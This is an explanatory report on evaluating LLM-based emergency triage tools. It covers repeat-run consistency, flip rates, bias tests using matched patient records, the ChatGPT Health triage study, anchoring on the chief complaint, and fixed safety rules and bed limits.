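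A hospital cannot control **changes in a hosted model**, because the provider can update or withdraw it at any time. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) had to switch one of their triage tools from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 for part of their tests because GPT-4o was no longer available. Unannounced updates are harder to notice than withdrawals. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) put 1,273 examination questions three times to 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and attach a probability to each. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of the questions got the same answer in all three runs. The researchers name unreported updates by the provider as one possible cause of the changes.

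A model can give the same answer on every run while the probability behind it changes. One of these models, JEV, gave the same answer to 98.1% of the questions in all three runs, but exactly the same set of probabilities for only 44.6%. This matters in any system with an operating threshold, the risk score above which it recommends a more urgent level or raises an alert. If the threshold is 0.90, a patient who scores 0.89 on one run and 0.91 on the next gets two different recommendations.

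**Retrieval** adds variation when a system looks up documents or records before it answers. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an LLM agent that triages blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings sent from patients' homes. The agent decides which parts of the patient's record to fetch. It always fetched diagnoses and medications, but it opened the clinical notes for only 54% of readings and made 6 to 24 look-ups per reading, so two runs on the same patient can use different evidence.

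A fixed risk model performs the same calculation every time, so its results vary mainly because of differences in data entry. Suppose one nurse records that the 62-year-old man with diabetes takes a sulfonylurea, and another leaves the drug list blank because the patient cannot remember the drug's name. If the software treats a blank as "takes no drugs", he may get level 2 from the first nurse and level 3 from the second. Heerschap and colleagues built a tool that counted every undocumented symptom as absent. In their simulations, 78% of the patients' answers were "no", and nobody could tell how many of those meant only that the symptom was not documented.

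A full test therefore has two parts. Testers resubmit an identical file to measure the consistency of the software alone, and two nurses independently enter the same patient's information to measure its consistency as the hospital will use it. The experiments below cover only the first part.

### Choosing the cases and freezing the system

The test set needs critical patients and patients on the border between two levels, because an average over ordinary arrivals can hide inconsistent answers for both groups. Kim and colleagues ran 100 home readings through their agent five times each. The overall kappa was 0.85, but agreement varied by category. It was almost perfect for "not an issue" (kappa 0.92), which accounted for more than half of the 500 runs, and lower for "urgent" (0.62). Only 18 runs returned "emergency", so the 95% confidence interval for that category, 0.37 to 1.00, was too wide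 to be of much use. A hospital should report consistency separately for each triage level and include enough level 1 and 2 patients to give reliable estimates for those levels.

Before the first run, the testers record and hold constant everything that could change the answer: the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the documents the system can search, and any threshold. They start each run in a new session so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. They also decide in advance how to count a refusal, an error message or a blank. Freyer and colleagues resubmitted failed questions up to ten times. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a nurse triaging a patient sees the failure, so a triage test should count failures as a separate outcome.

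Running the whole set again a few weeks later with the same recorded settings helps distinguish sampling variation from changes in a hosted model. If answers differ more between the two sessions than within either one, something has probably changed at the provider's end.

### Modal consistency and flip rate

Two simple measures summarise the results. Modal consistency is the average share of runs that give a case its most frequent level:

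modal consistency = sum over all cases of (runs at the case's most frequent level ÷ runs of that case) ÷ number of cases

Flip rate is the share of cases whose level changes at least once:

flip rate = cases with more than one level across their runs ÷ number of cases

The table shows five invented patients, each of whom a system has assessed ten times.

| Patient | Reference level | Runs at level 2 | Runs at level 3 | Runs at level 4 | Share at most frequent level | Changed? |
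|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chest pain | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | No |
| B, weakness, takes a sulfonylurea | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| C, abdominal pain | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| D, sprained ankle | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | No |
| E, sudden severe headache | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | No |

The shares add up to 4.5, so modal consistency is 4.5 ÷ 5 = 0.90. Two of the five patients changed level, so the flip rate is 40%. Both figures describe the same 50 runs, but a vendor who quotes only 0.90 makes the system look much more consistent than one who quotes 40%.

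Modal consistency can make a system look more consistent than it is because the score can never fall to zero. A system that alternated evenly between two levels for every patient would still score 0.50. At a score of 0.85, if each patient's answers fall on at most two levels, a nurse who asks twice will get two different answers between 15% and 26% of the time, depending on how the variation is spread across patients. Neither the score nor the rate of differing answers reflects how far apart the answers are, so a jump from level 2 to level 4 counts the same as a jump from 2 to 3. Listing separately every patient who moved between levels 2 and 3 is useful because that boundary usually determines who can wait.

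### How many runs are enough

A short test can miss rare changes. Suppose a patient gets a triage level other than the usual one in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that ten runs all give the usual level is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so more than a third of such patients would look stable in a ten-run test.

| Runs per case | Chance of seeing no change |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
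| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 29 | 5% |

The flip rate rises with the number of runs, so a figure from three runs cannot be compared with one from twenty. Modal consistency depends less on the number of runs, but tests with very few runs inflate it too. A patient whom the system places at level 2 half the time and level 3 the other half will score at least 0.67 in any test of three runs, although the true value is 0.50.

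Running each case more times does not make up for testing too few patients. If three of 50 cases change triage level between runs, the flip rate is 6%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 16%. A hospital with a fixed budget could run every case ten times, then run the critical and borderline cases another twenty times.

### Reading a guideline and executing it

The most informative repeated-run experiment so far is on telephone triage. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran 50 written scenarios ten times through each of four methods. All four used the same LLM, GPT-5.2, so the differences in their results come from the other parts of each method.

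In the first method, the LLM answered directly. In the second, it searched the web for triage guidance before answering. In the third, software helped the LLM select one of 314 telephone guidelines that nurses use, and the LLM then read the whole guideline and chose a level of care. The fourth method, which gives the paper its name, selected a guideline in the same way, but the LLM then answered each of the guideline's questions with yes or no. One such question is whether a vomiting patient has brought up red blood or black material, other than a few red streaks that appeared only once. A fixed rule then assigned the most urgent level that had a "yes", so the LLM never chose the level itself.

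| Method | Average accuracy | Modal consistency | Flip rate | Right on every run | Wrong on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 65.8% | 0.946 | 20% | 28 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| LLM with web search | 70.6% | 0.922 | 26% | 28 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| LLM reads the guideline | 91.8% | 0.970 | 12% | 43 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| LLM executes the guideline | 96.6% | 0.974 | 6% | 47 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

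Web search made the answers slightly more accurate on average but the least stable of the four setups, perhaps because each search can bring up different pages. Most of the improvement came from access to the right guideline. In a single run on the full set of 566 scenarios, scored on a finer scale, accuracy was 47% for the LLM alone, 90% when it read the guideline and 95% when it executed the guideline.

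Executing a guideline has a smaller advantage over reading it. Modal consistency is almost identical, and the flip rates of 6% and 12% represent three scenarios and six, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy is better supported because it also appears in the larger set. Janiszewski and colleagues attribute this gain to following the guideline in order, since a model that reads it as a whole can miss the rule that the most urgent positive finding decides the result. Execution also shows which question settled the case, a benefit the figures don't measure.

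These results come from favourable conditions, because the publisher of the guidelines wrote each scenario to test a particular guideline question. When the researchers ran the executing system on two outside sets of written cases, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that those cases lacked details needed to apply the guidelines. Real callers leave out details too, so a hospital cannot assume a flip rate of 6% for its own patients. The scenarios also contain no measured vital signs, which an emergency department would have.

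### Steady and wrong

The last two columns of the table separate consistency from correctness. The LLM alone changed its answer in ten scenarios, was right every time in 28, and gave the same wrong answer on all ten runs in the remaining 12. A nurse who doubted one of those wrong answers and re-entered the case would have got the same answer again, which would have seemed to confirm it. Similarly, the system in the invented example wrongly gives Patient E's severe headache level 3 every time, which raises its consistency score even though she is left waiting.

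Heerschap and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They used their evaluation framework, SAFE-Triage, to compare two tools that question patients before they reach hospital. One was a prompted LLM, and the other used a fixed statistical model to set the ESI level and an LLM to write the accompanying text. The researchers built 40 cases from American hospital records and ran each case 20 times through each tool. Modal consistency for the ESI level was 0.85 for the prompted LLM and 1.00 for the fixed model.

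The fixed model was more consistent than the prompted LLM but less accurate. In a separate test on 10,030 recorded visits, the fixed model matched the nurse's level in 42.8% of cases and the LLM in 57.5%. The fixed model under-triaged 29.8% of patients, against 13.1% for the LLM. Of the patients whom nurses had placed at level 1, the fixed model put 45.1% at level 3 or a less urgent level. The comparison favoured the fixed model, because the researchers had fitted it to the same visits. The absolute error rates are less reliable, because the nurses had seen the patients and their vital signs, while neither tool had, and every patient was later admitted to hospital. The tools also differed in several ways, so the result does not prove that fixed models are worse in general, but it does show that a perfect consistency score is not evidence of safety.

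Both scores also depend on what the researchers repeated. Each run of the prompted LLM was a new conversation with a simulated patient, itself an LLM, so its score of 0.85 partly reflects changes in the questions and replies. The fixed model calculated its triage level from stored case data and ignored the conversation, so it was bound to score 1.00. An LLM then turned that level into advice for the patient, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor, which scored 0.96 for consistency. A buyer should therefore test the output that people will act on, since a stable triage level inside the software does not guarantee stable advice.

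Outside emergency care, Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, gave 23 LLMs the same 20 invented referral letters three times and asked how long each patient could safely wait, from one day to twelve months. He ran this test with a short prompt and again with a longer one that explained local expectations and gave examples for most categories. The best models matched the specialists' consensus on 18 of the 20 referrals, often on all three runs. The longer prompt considerably narrowed the differences between models and raised the share of unanimous correct answers among the weaker ones, but models still assigned some patients too long a wait.

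Three runs are too few to show that a model is stable, and the scoring could hide changes. For eight referrals, the specialists accepted either of two neighbouring categories. Roberts counted both as correct, so a model that switched between them would have been marked correct on every run. This is fair when measuring accuracy, but borderline patients are the most likely to get different categories on different runs, so a consistency test has to compare the raw categories.

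A claim that a model is stable also needs evidence from repeated runs. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM on about 117,000 visits to a children's hospital. On 353 other visits, its disagreement with the nurses' triage levels fell from 51.7% before training to 25.9% after. They describe the trained model as more stable but report no repeated runs, so the study shows better agreement with nurses but not whether the model gives the same patient the same answer each time. A practical advantage is that the model is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, where no outside provider can change it.

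### Compared with human variation

Clinicians are inconsistent too, so a fair test should compare a system's variation with theirs. Kim and colleagues had six clinicians, three physicians and three nurse practitioners, grade 500 home readings as an emergency, urgent, for later review, or not an issue. Pairs of clinicians chose the same category for 59.7% of the readings they both graded. When the clinicians regraded 20 readings, they repeated their earlier judgement 75.8% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 55% to 95%. Their most serious differences were over emergencies. Of the cases that two colleagues agreed were emergencies, one nurse practitioner recognised one in eight, while one physician recognised four in five.

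The agent gave the same category on all five runs for 83 of 100 readings, a flip rate of 17%. Kim and colleagues conclude that it was more consistent than most of the clinicians, but the two figures come from different readings, which weakens the comparison. About 10% of the agent's repeated runs returned "urgent" or "emergency", whereas it put 33% of the 500 readings that the clinicians graded in those categories. Its consistency test therefore contained far fewer of the cases on which its answers varied most.

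The study has other limits. Every author worked for the company that built the agent. The data were historical, and the patients were chronically ill people at home, for whom even an emergency meant a call within 60 minutes. The clinicians saw a prepared summary, while the agent could search the full record. The study therefore does not show how the agent would compare with a triage nurse who has the patient in front of her.

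Specialists reading referral letters also disagree. In Roberts's study, all four rheumatologists chose the same category for only half of the referrals, but were within one category of each other for 90%. A hospital can get a more relevant figure by asking its own triage nurses to assign levels to the test cases twice, several weeks apart.

A system that varies less than the nurses can still do more harm when it is wrong. A consistent error in the software affects every similar patient on every shift, whereas a nurse's blind spot affects the patients she sees and may not be shared by a colleague on the next shift. A hospital that sets a limit for variation should therefore set a separate limit for cases the system gets wrong on every run.

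### What the remedies cost

**Fixed settings** are the simplest remedy. Setting the temperature to zero and pinning the model version removes much of the variation in an LLM's answers. This does not make the answers more accurate, and it hides how close a decision was. Patient B, whose answers were split six to four, would now get the same level every time. A small difference in how a nurse words the complaint could still change the result. When the provider withdraws the pinned version, the hospital also has to repeat its tests on the replacement. Running a model locally avoids that, but the hospital then has to maintain it.

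Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the effect of occasional deviations, but it also reinforces the more common answer when that answer is wrong. If a system assigns a patient the correct level 2 in 60% of runs and level 3 in the rest, a vote of five runs is correct 68% of the time. If those proportions are reversed, the vote is correct only 32% of the time, which makes under-triage more likely than with a single run. Voting would not help with the 12 scenarios that the LLM alone always got wrong in the telephone experiment.

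If the model flags a patient as urgent in 40% of runs, taking the most urgent of five answers would catch that patient 92% of the time, but it would also increase over-triage. A third option is to ask a human when the runs disagree.

Repeated runs also take time and money. The home-monitoring agent needed a median of 94.5 seconds and $0.34 per reading. Five runs would cost about $1.70 and take nearly eight minutes if run one after another, which is longer than many triage assessments. Running them at the same time would be faster but cost the same.

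A separate technique is to take a majority vote among copies of a model that have been given different instructions, but the evidence for it in triage is poor. Aljohani and colleagues gave three copies of their trained model different roles, such as putting safety first or following the guideline strictly, and took the majority vote. Disagreement with the nurses rose from 25.9% to 33.2%, and under-triage rose from 13.4% to 25.0%. When the copies were given one another's reasons and voted again, disagreement rose to 43.8%.

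The telephone experiment suggests that fixed rules around the model can improve accuracy as well as consistency, because the LLM no longer makes the final decision. Their success depends on the guideline and on how the software uses it. When Aljohani and colleagues let their trained model look up passages from the ESI handbook, without any rule to execute, disagreement rose to 66.2%.

Rules also need complete information. The telephone system treats anything the note does not mention as absent, so if a nurse forgets to ask about chest pain, the system treats the patient as having none. In 9 of the 566 scenarios, it found no positive answer and returned no recommendation, although the cases had been written to fit its guidelines. On one of the outside sets, such blanks made up more than half of the errors. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version that can mark a finding as unknown,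 then either ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

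## Testing whether the answer changes only when it should

A system can give an unchanged patient the same triage level on every run and still respond wrongly when the patient's details change. It might lower a man's urgency because a nurse noted that he visits often, or leave him at level 3 after a blood test shows that he is in danger. Repeating the same case cannot reveal either failure, so testers have to change one detail at a time and compare the answers.

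In an invariance test, testers change a detail that should not matter and check that the triage level stays the same. In a responsiveness test, they add clinically important evidence and check that the level changes. A system needs to pass both, because a program that assigned level 3 to everyone would score perfectly on invariance, and one that raised the urgency after every new sentence could do well on responsiveness.

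### Building matched pairs

Both tests use matched pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ in a single detail. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, express the invariance test as an equation:

f(clinical facts, profile A) = f(clinical facts, profile B)

Here f is the level the system assigns, and a profile is a combination such as "Black woman" or "White man". If the two sides differ and nothing else changed, the profile caused the difference.

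The answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the detail being tested. An added sentence makes the record longer and pushes later facts further down, so testers can compare its effect with that of a neutral sentence of the same length in the same place. An LLM may give different answers to identical inputs, so testers need to run each version several times before drawing much from a difference. An edit can create an impossible patient, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy, and a clinician should remove such cases from the test set.

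### Who decides what is irrelevant

Emergency physicians and triage nurses should decide and write down, before the first test run, which details should not change the answer, because afterwards it is too easy to find a clinical reason for an embarrassing result. They have to judge each detail together with the patient's complaint, because few details are irrelevant for every patient.

Age is the clearest example because the ESI's vital-sign limits depend on it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave its models rules under which a heart rate of 130 is acceptable in a two-year-old but above the limit for a four-year-old.

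The ESI has no such limits for sex, but sex can still affect the correct level. Sudden low abdominal pain and light-headedness in a woman of 28 may mean a ruptured pregnancy outside the womb. Changing "woman" to "man" removes that possibility, so a less urgent level may be correct. The same edit to a record of a sprained ankle should not change the level.

Lee, Shang and colleagues assumed that neither sex nor race should change the triage level, but acknowledged that sex may sometimes justify a different one. In the first version of their study, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), they thought it reasonable to hide both attributes from a triage model. They were more cautious in the 2026 version, because hiding the attributes can also discard useful clinical information. A hospital can keep sex in the input and limit the invariance test to complaints for which its clinicians agree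 that sex makes no difference.

### A worked pair and the direction of change

Suppose a system recommends level 2 for the 62-year-old man with diabetes. The testers write two altered versions of his record. (The patients and counts in this example are invented.)

| Added to the record | Level it should give | Level it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | Starting point |
| "Well known to the department, 14 visits this year" | 2 | 3 | Fails the invariance test with a downgrade |
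| "Now hard to rouse, blood sugar 32 mg/dL" | 1 | 2 | Fails the responsiveness test by not moving |

One pair proves little, so the testers add the frequent-visitor label to 200 records. The level stays the same in 184, becomes less urgent in 14 and becomes more urgent in 2. The testers should report 7% downgraded and 1% upgraded, not just 8% changed, because a downgrade is usually more harmful than an upgrade. If the label were equally likely to move the level in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

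Reporting only the average change would obscure even more. Suppose that 40 of the 200 patients started at level 2 and that 10 of the downgrades were among them. The label then moved a quarter of the level 2 patients into a group that can wait, but if every change was by one level, it moved the average patient by only 0.06 of a level.

A system would also fail if its changes were split evenly between upgrades and downgrades. Eight of each would show no overall bias, but the system would still have rated eight patients as less urgent for no clinical reason.

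For the responsiveness test, the testers count how many patients reached the level the new evidence requires, how many did not move far enough and how many moved the wrong way. They leave out patients the system had already placed at the required level.

### Race and sex

Lee and colleagues applied the invariance test to 205 patients from a public set of emergency records. They wrote 12 versions of each patient's record, combining two sexes with six racial groups. After they removed patients with mostly missing data, 190 patients and 2,280 versions remained. Seven LLMs then assigned ESI levels at a temperature of zero.

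Five of the seven models gave significantly different triage levels by race, and three of those five also did so by sex. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, giving Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. The difference is two-thirds of a level, although Lee and colleagues call it nearly a full level.

Some of their other conclusions also go further than their figures support. They write that every model showed a significant bias, but their results show none for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini. They also write that White men were consistently the least favoured group, but White men came last in only three of the seven models, once in a tie.

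In the 2023 Kaiser study, Black men were 41% more likely to be under-triaged than White women, according to *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026). Unexpectedly, the two GPT-4o models and the two Claude 3 models gave Black patients more urgent levels on average than White patients of the same sex. Lee and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of safety training late in a model's development, but they did not test it. A hospital therefore cannot assume that an LLM will copy its nurses' biases, so it has to look for differences in both directions.

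When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to reason step by step before answering, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and White men shrank from 0.66 of a level to 0.23. In GPT-4o, however, the combined effect of sex and race was significant only with step-by-step reasoning.

All these results are average triage levels, so they do not show how many patients moved from level 2 to level 3, which is the number a hospital needs.

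### Stigmatising details

Medical records also contain details that lead staff to take patients less seriously, such as frequent visits or a psychiatric history. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such details in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*, published in npj Digital Medicine. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), an article from their university, UT Southwestern, the researchers used records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open-source LLMs which patient was more likely to deteriorate and which should go first. Given only neutral information,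 all three chose the higher-risk patient much more often than by chance.

The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who later deteriorated. If the model switched its choice to the other patient, the change was harmful. This test has an advantage over comparing average triage levels because the patients' outcomes show which direction of change is dangerous, and no panel has to agree on the correct level.

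Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of added detail. A frequent-visitor label caused harmful switches in every model and both sets of records, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect was smaller. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

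Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the two wordings did not always contain the same facts. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin that day faces immediate risks that a patient in stable treatment does not, so part of the measured effect may come from the different facts. But those risks are a reason for more urgent care, so a model that lowers the patient's priority has still made an error.

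The models compared two patients at a time, whereas a triage nurse assigns a level to each arrival, so a patient ranked lower in one comparison would not necessarily drop a level. The size of the effect varied considerably between models. Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patient outcomes before use.

### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers health questions from the public. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in Nature Medicine. They used short written cases called vignettes. Each of 30 scenarios had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added objective findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

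The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which combined four details:

- the patient's race
- the patient's sex
- whether family or friends had played down the symptoms
- whether the patient faced an obstacle such as cost or transport

This produced 960 responses, one for each combination. Three physicians had set the correct answers on a four-level scale from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

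ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%) to two emergency scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it sent the patient to the emergency department. The errors therefore show a serious weakness with patients who are getting worse but can still talk and drink. In Fox News' *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests*, Ramaswamy described the result as missing more than half of genuine emergencies, but 51.6% is the error rate for these two scenarios, not an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

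The paired versions of each scenario also test responsiveness. For patients who could safely stay at home, over-triage fell from 95.3% to 34.4% when the vignette included the findings. In ketoacidosis, the findings weakened advice that they should have made firmer, as the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows. With symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses. With laboratory results that confirmed the diagnosis, it advised waiting in 5 of 16, and some of its explanations cited normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

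ChatGPT Health failed the invariance test in a mental health scenario. It showed a crisis-line message to a man with suicidal thoughts in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide, the message appeared in none of the 16 responses. In another scenario, the added findings increased the number of responses with the message from 7 to 16.

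### How context changed the advice

Of the four details that Ramaswamy and colleagues varied, only reassurance from family or friends had a significant effect, and only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with reassurance and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. Shifts were therefore four times as common with reassurance, not nearly twelve times, as the published odds ratio of 11.7 could suggest.

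The evidence on the direction of the shifts is weaker. Of the 40 shifts, eight of which occurred without reassurance, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with reassurance, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. The study does not establish that reassurance made the advice less safe, although it clearly made the advice less stable.

Race had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for White patients, and the data are compatible with a true rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for White patients. The prompts also named race only when the patient was Black, so the pairs measure the effect of mentioning race rather than of changing it.

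*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises the study's prompt, which told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. The critics argue that LLMs behave differently when they pick a letter than when they write freely, and that a test with a single template cannot separate this effect from the model's ability. The options may have added to the problem. None lay between "within 24-48 hours" and "go to the ER now", although several of ChatGPT Health's explanations called for prompt treatment.

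Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a single-letter answer leaves out the conditional advice an ordinary conversation might produce. They also argue that the test was probably lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. The objection to single-letter answers is strong for a consumer chatbot, whose users can answer follow-up questions, but weaker for hospital triage, where the system has to produce one level. Hospital testers should still use the format that nurses will see and repeat part of the test with a second template.

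### Anchoring on the chief complaint

The ChatGPT Health prompts supplied every fact at once, whereas a triage nurse collects facts through conversation. Srirag and colleagues tested how six LLMs respond as such a conversation progresses. They used 425 conversations that LLMs had generated from hospital records and 50 that emergency clinicians had written. Each model assigned an ESI level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points, the last at the end of the conversation.

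More evidence did not help. From complete written records, the models reached weighted kappas between 0.592 and 0.701. From the generated conversations they all scored lower, and their scores levelled off after the first four turns. The researchers then removed or moved parts of the text to find out which parts mattered:

- **Without the opening turns**, kappa shifted by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first point, and the effect lasted to the end of the conversation.
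- **With the opening turns moved to the end**, scores returned to normal once the models reached them.
- **Without some of the later turns**, agreement hardly changed.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, the habit of relying too heavily on the first information received.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both found warning signs in the later turns, and found more of them in the sickest patients, but the models did not use that evidence properly. In the four models whose internal probabilities the researchers could measure, the probability of the correct triage level typically fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end of the conversation.

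In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose at each point to assign a level or wait. Most models decided by the halfway point. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns and reached kappas of 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the paper's abstract gives their range as 0.887 to 0.929. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.295, compared with 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6.

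The gap is so wide that the materials probably explain part of it. The software generated each conversation from a case with a known level, and it may have made that level clearer to clinicians than it would be in a real patient. The conversations also covered the five levels in roughly equal numbers, while real departments see few level 1 patients. The older GPT-5.2 outscored two experienced nurses in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, so LLMs do not always do badly on written triage cases. But missing information cannot explain the models' low scores here, because the clinicians read the same conversations.

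Longer reasoning, an instruction to plan before answering and a majority vote over five runs did not raise the scores above the early plateau. Every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every point in the conversation. A hospital can check for the same weakness with a matched pair of cases that differ only in the order of the facts. Testers put a decisive finding, such as new confusion, at the start of one version and at the end of the other, and the model should assign both the same triage level.

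### What written cases leave out

A vignette contains only what its author wrote, so it may leave out the patient's appearance, and it rarely includes the mistakes and blanks that a hurried nurse leaves in a record. Altered hospital records are more realistic, but they too are finished documents, so neither kind of test can show whether nurses follow a wrong recommendation, whether a downgraded patient waits longer, or whether the delay does harm.

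Accuracy on vignettes, like kappa, depends on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six LLMs had an overall accuracy of 89.11% on 50 vignettes, but half of these needed immediate emergency evaluation, and the models generally recognised those cases well. They more often confused routine clinic visits with home observation, and such errors would reduce accuracy more in a population with fewer emergencies.

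Results for one model also say little about its successor. In a test of respiratory questions, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. In high-risk cases the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%. These figures are much lower than the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, but the cases and the product were different, so they do not show that a later version has corrected the asthma error. The main results above cover only these versions:

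| Study | Models tested | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, o3-mini | Hospital records with race and sex altered |
| Jarrett and colleagues | Three open-source LLMs | Pairs of patients from the records of two hospitals |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health on 9–11 January 2026, running GPT-5 mini according to the study log | 60 vignettes |
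| Srirag and colleagues | Gemma 4 (E4B and 31B), Qwen 3.5 (9B and 27B), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 | 475 generated or clinician-written conversations |

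## Testing fixed safety rules and resource limits

Matched pairs show how a system's answer changes when a patient's details change, but some answers are unacceptable whatever else the record contains. An adult with an oxygen saturation of 80% should never receive triage level 4, and a department cannot put five patients in four bays. A hospital can write down such rules before testing and count how often the system breaks them.

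### Conditions that software can check

A **clinical rule** sets a minimum urgency for a dangerous finding. It concerns one patient, so software can check it before the nurse sees the recommendation. In this illustrative rule, a lower number means a more urgent level:

if age ≥ 18 and oxygen saturation < 85%, then level ≤ 2

Such a rule needs exact fields, units and thresholds. The ESI's limits on vital signs are only reminders, so the nurse could leave the man with diabetes at level 3. If a hospital made the heart-rate limit of 100 binding, every feverish or anxious adult with a heart rate of 101 would move to level 2. A binding rule therefore usually needs a more extreme threshold than a reminder.

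A **performance floor** is a minimum for a group of decisions, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% for patients who belong at levels 1 and 2. No single recommendation can violate it, and software can check it only after someone has established which patients were urgent. The hospital has to fix the reference standard, the period and the allowance for chance in advance. Under a strict floor, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must meet the minimum. A system that found 180 of 200 urgent patients would only just pass, because its sensitivity would be 90% but the interval would start at about 85%.

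A **resource limit** covers all the assignments in force at one moment:

patients assigned to monitored bays ≤ monitored bays open

The software must check the current number of free bays and reserve one in a single step. Otherwise, two nurses at different screens may each see the last free bay and accept a recommendation to fill it. Each assignment was valid when the system proposed it, but together they exceed the limit.

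### Missing data and conflicting rules

If nobody has measured the patient's oxygen saturation, the program cannot apply the rule above. A program that treats the missing value as "not below 85%" lets the patient through unchecked. ALLMTS, the telephone system described earlier, has the same weakness. A safer program returns "unknown", asks for the measurement, and marks the triage level as provisional until the measurement arrives. The hospital also has to decide which complaints require which measurements, because requiring full vital signs from everyone would delay patients with minor injuries such as sprained fingers.

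Impossible values need the same treatment as missing ones. *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* (Alnuaimi, 2025) proposes a battlefield triage system that would flag an oxygen saturation of 500% and request a new reading.

Two rules that each set a minimum urgency cannot conflict, because the system can apply the more urgent one. But a rule that sets a maximum can conflict with them, for example if it assigns everyone who wants a repeat prescription to level 5. If one of those patients has an oxygen saturation of 82%, the system has to apply the minimum, and the hospital should write that order of precedence into the software.

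Clinical rules can also conflict with resource limits, as when a fifth patient qualifies for one of four bays. The system should keep that patient at level 2, report that no bay is free and alert the nurse in charge. If it changed the level to 3 instead, the records would show neither a shortage nor a rule violation, and the software would have automated a practice the Emergency Nurses Association warns against, which is downgrading patients because the department is crowded.

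### Where the rules sit

In the simplest design, the model proposes a triage level, and ordinary code then raises it if a rule requires. In Alnuaimi's plan, a model would produce a severity score, a guideline file would turn the score and vital signs into a colour, and a final rule would force red, the most urgent colour, if oxygen saturation were below 85%. Medics could edit the guideline files without changing the program. That makes updates easy, but a typing mistake could disable a rule, and Alnuaimi lists faulty files as a risk. The paper reports no test results.

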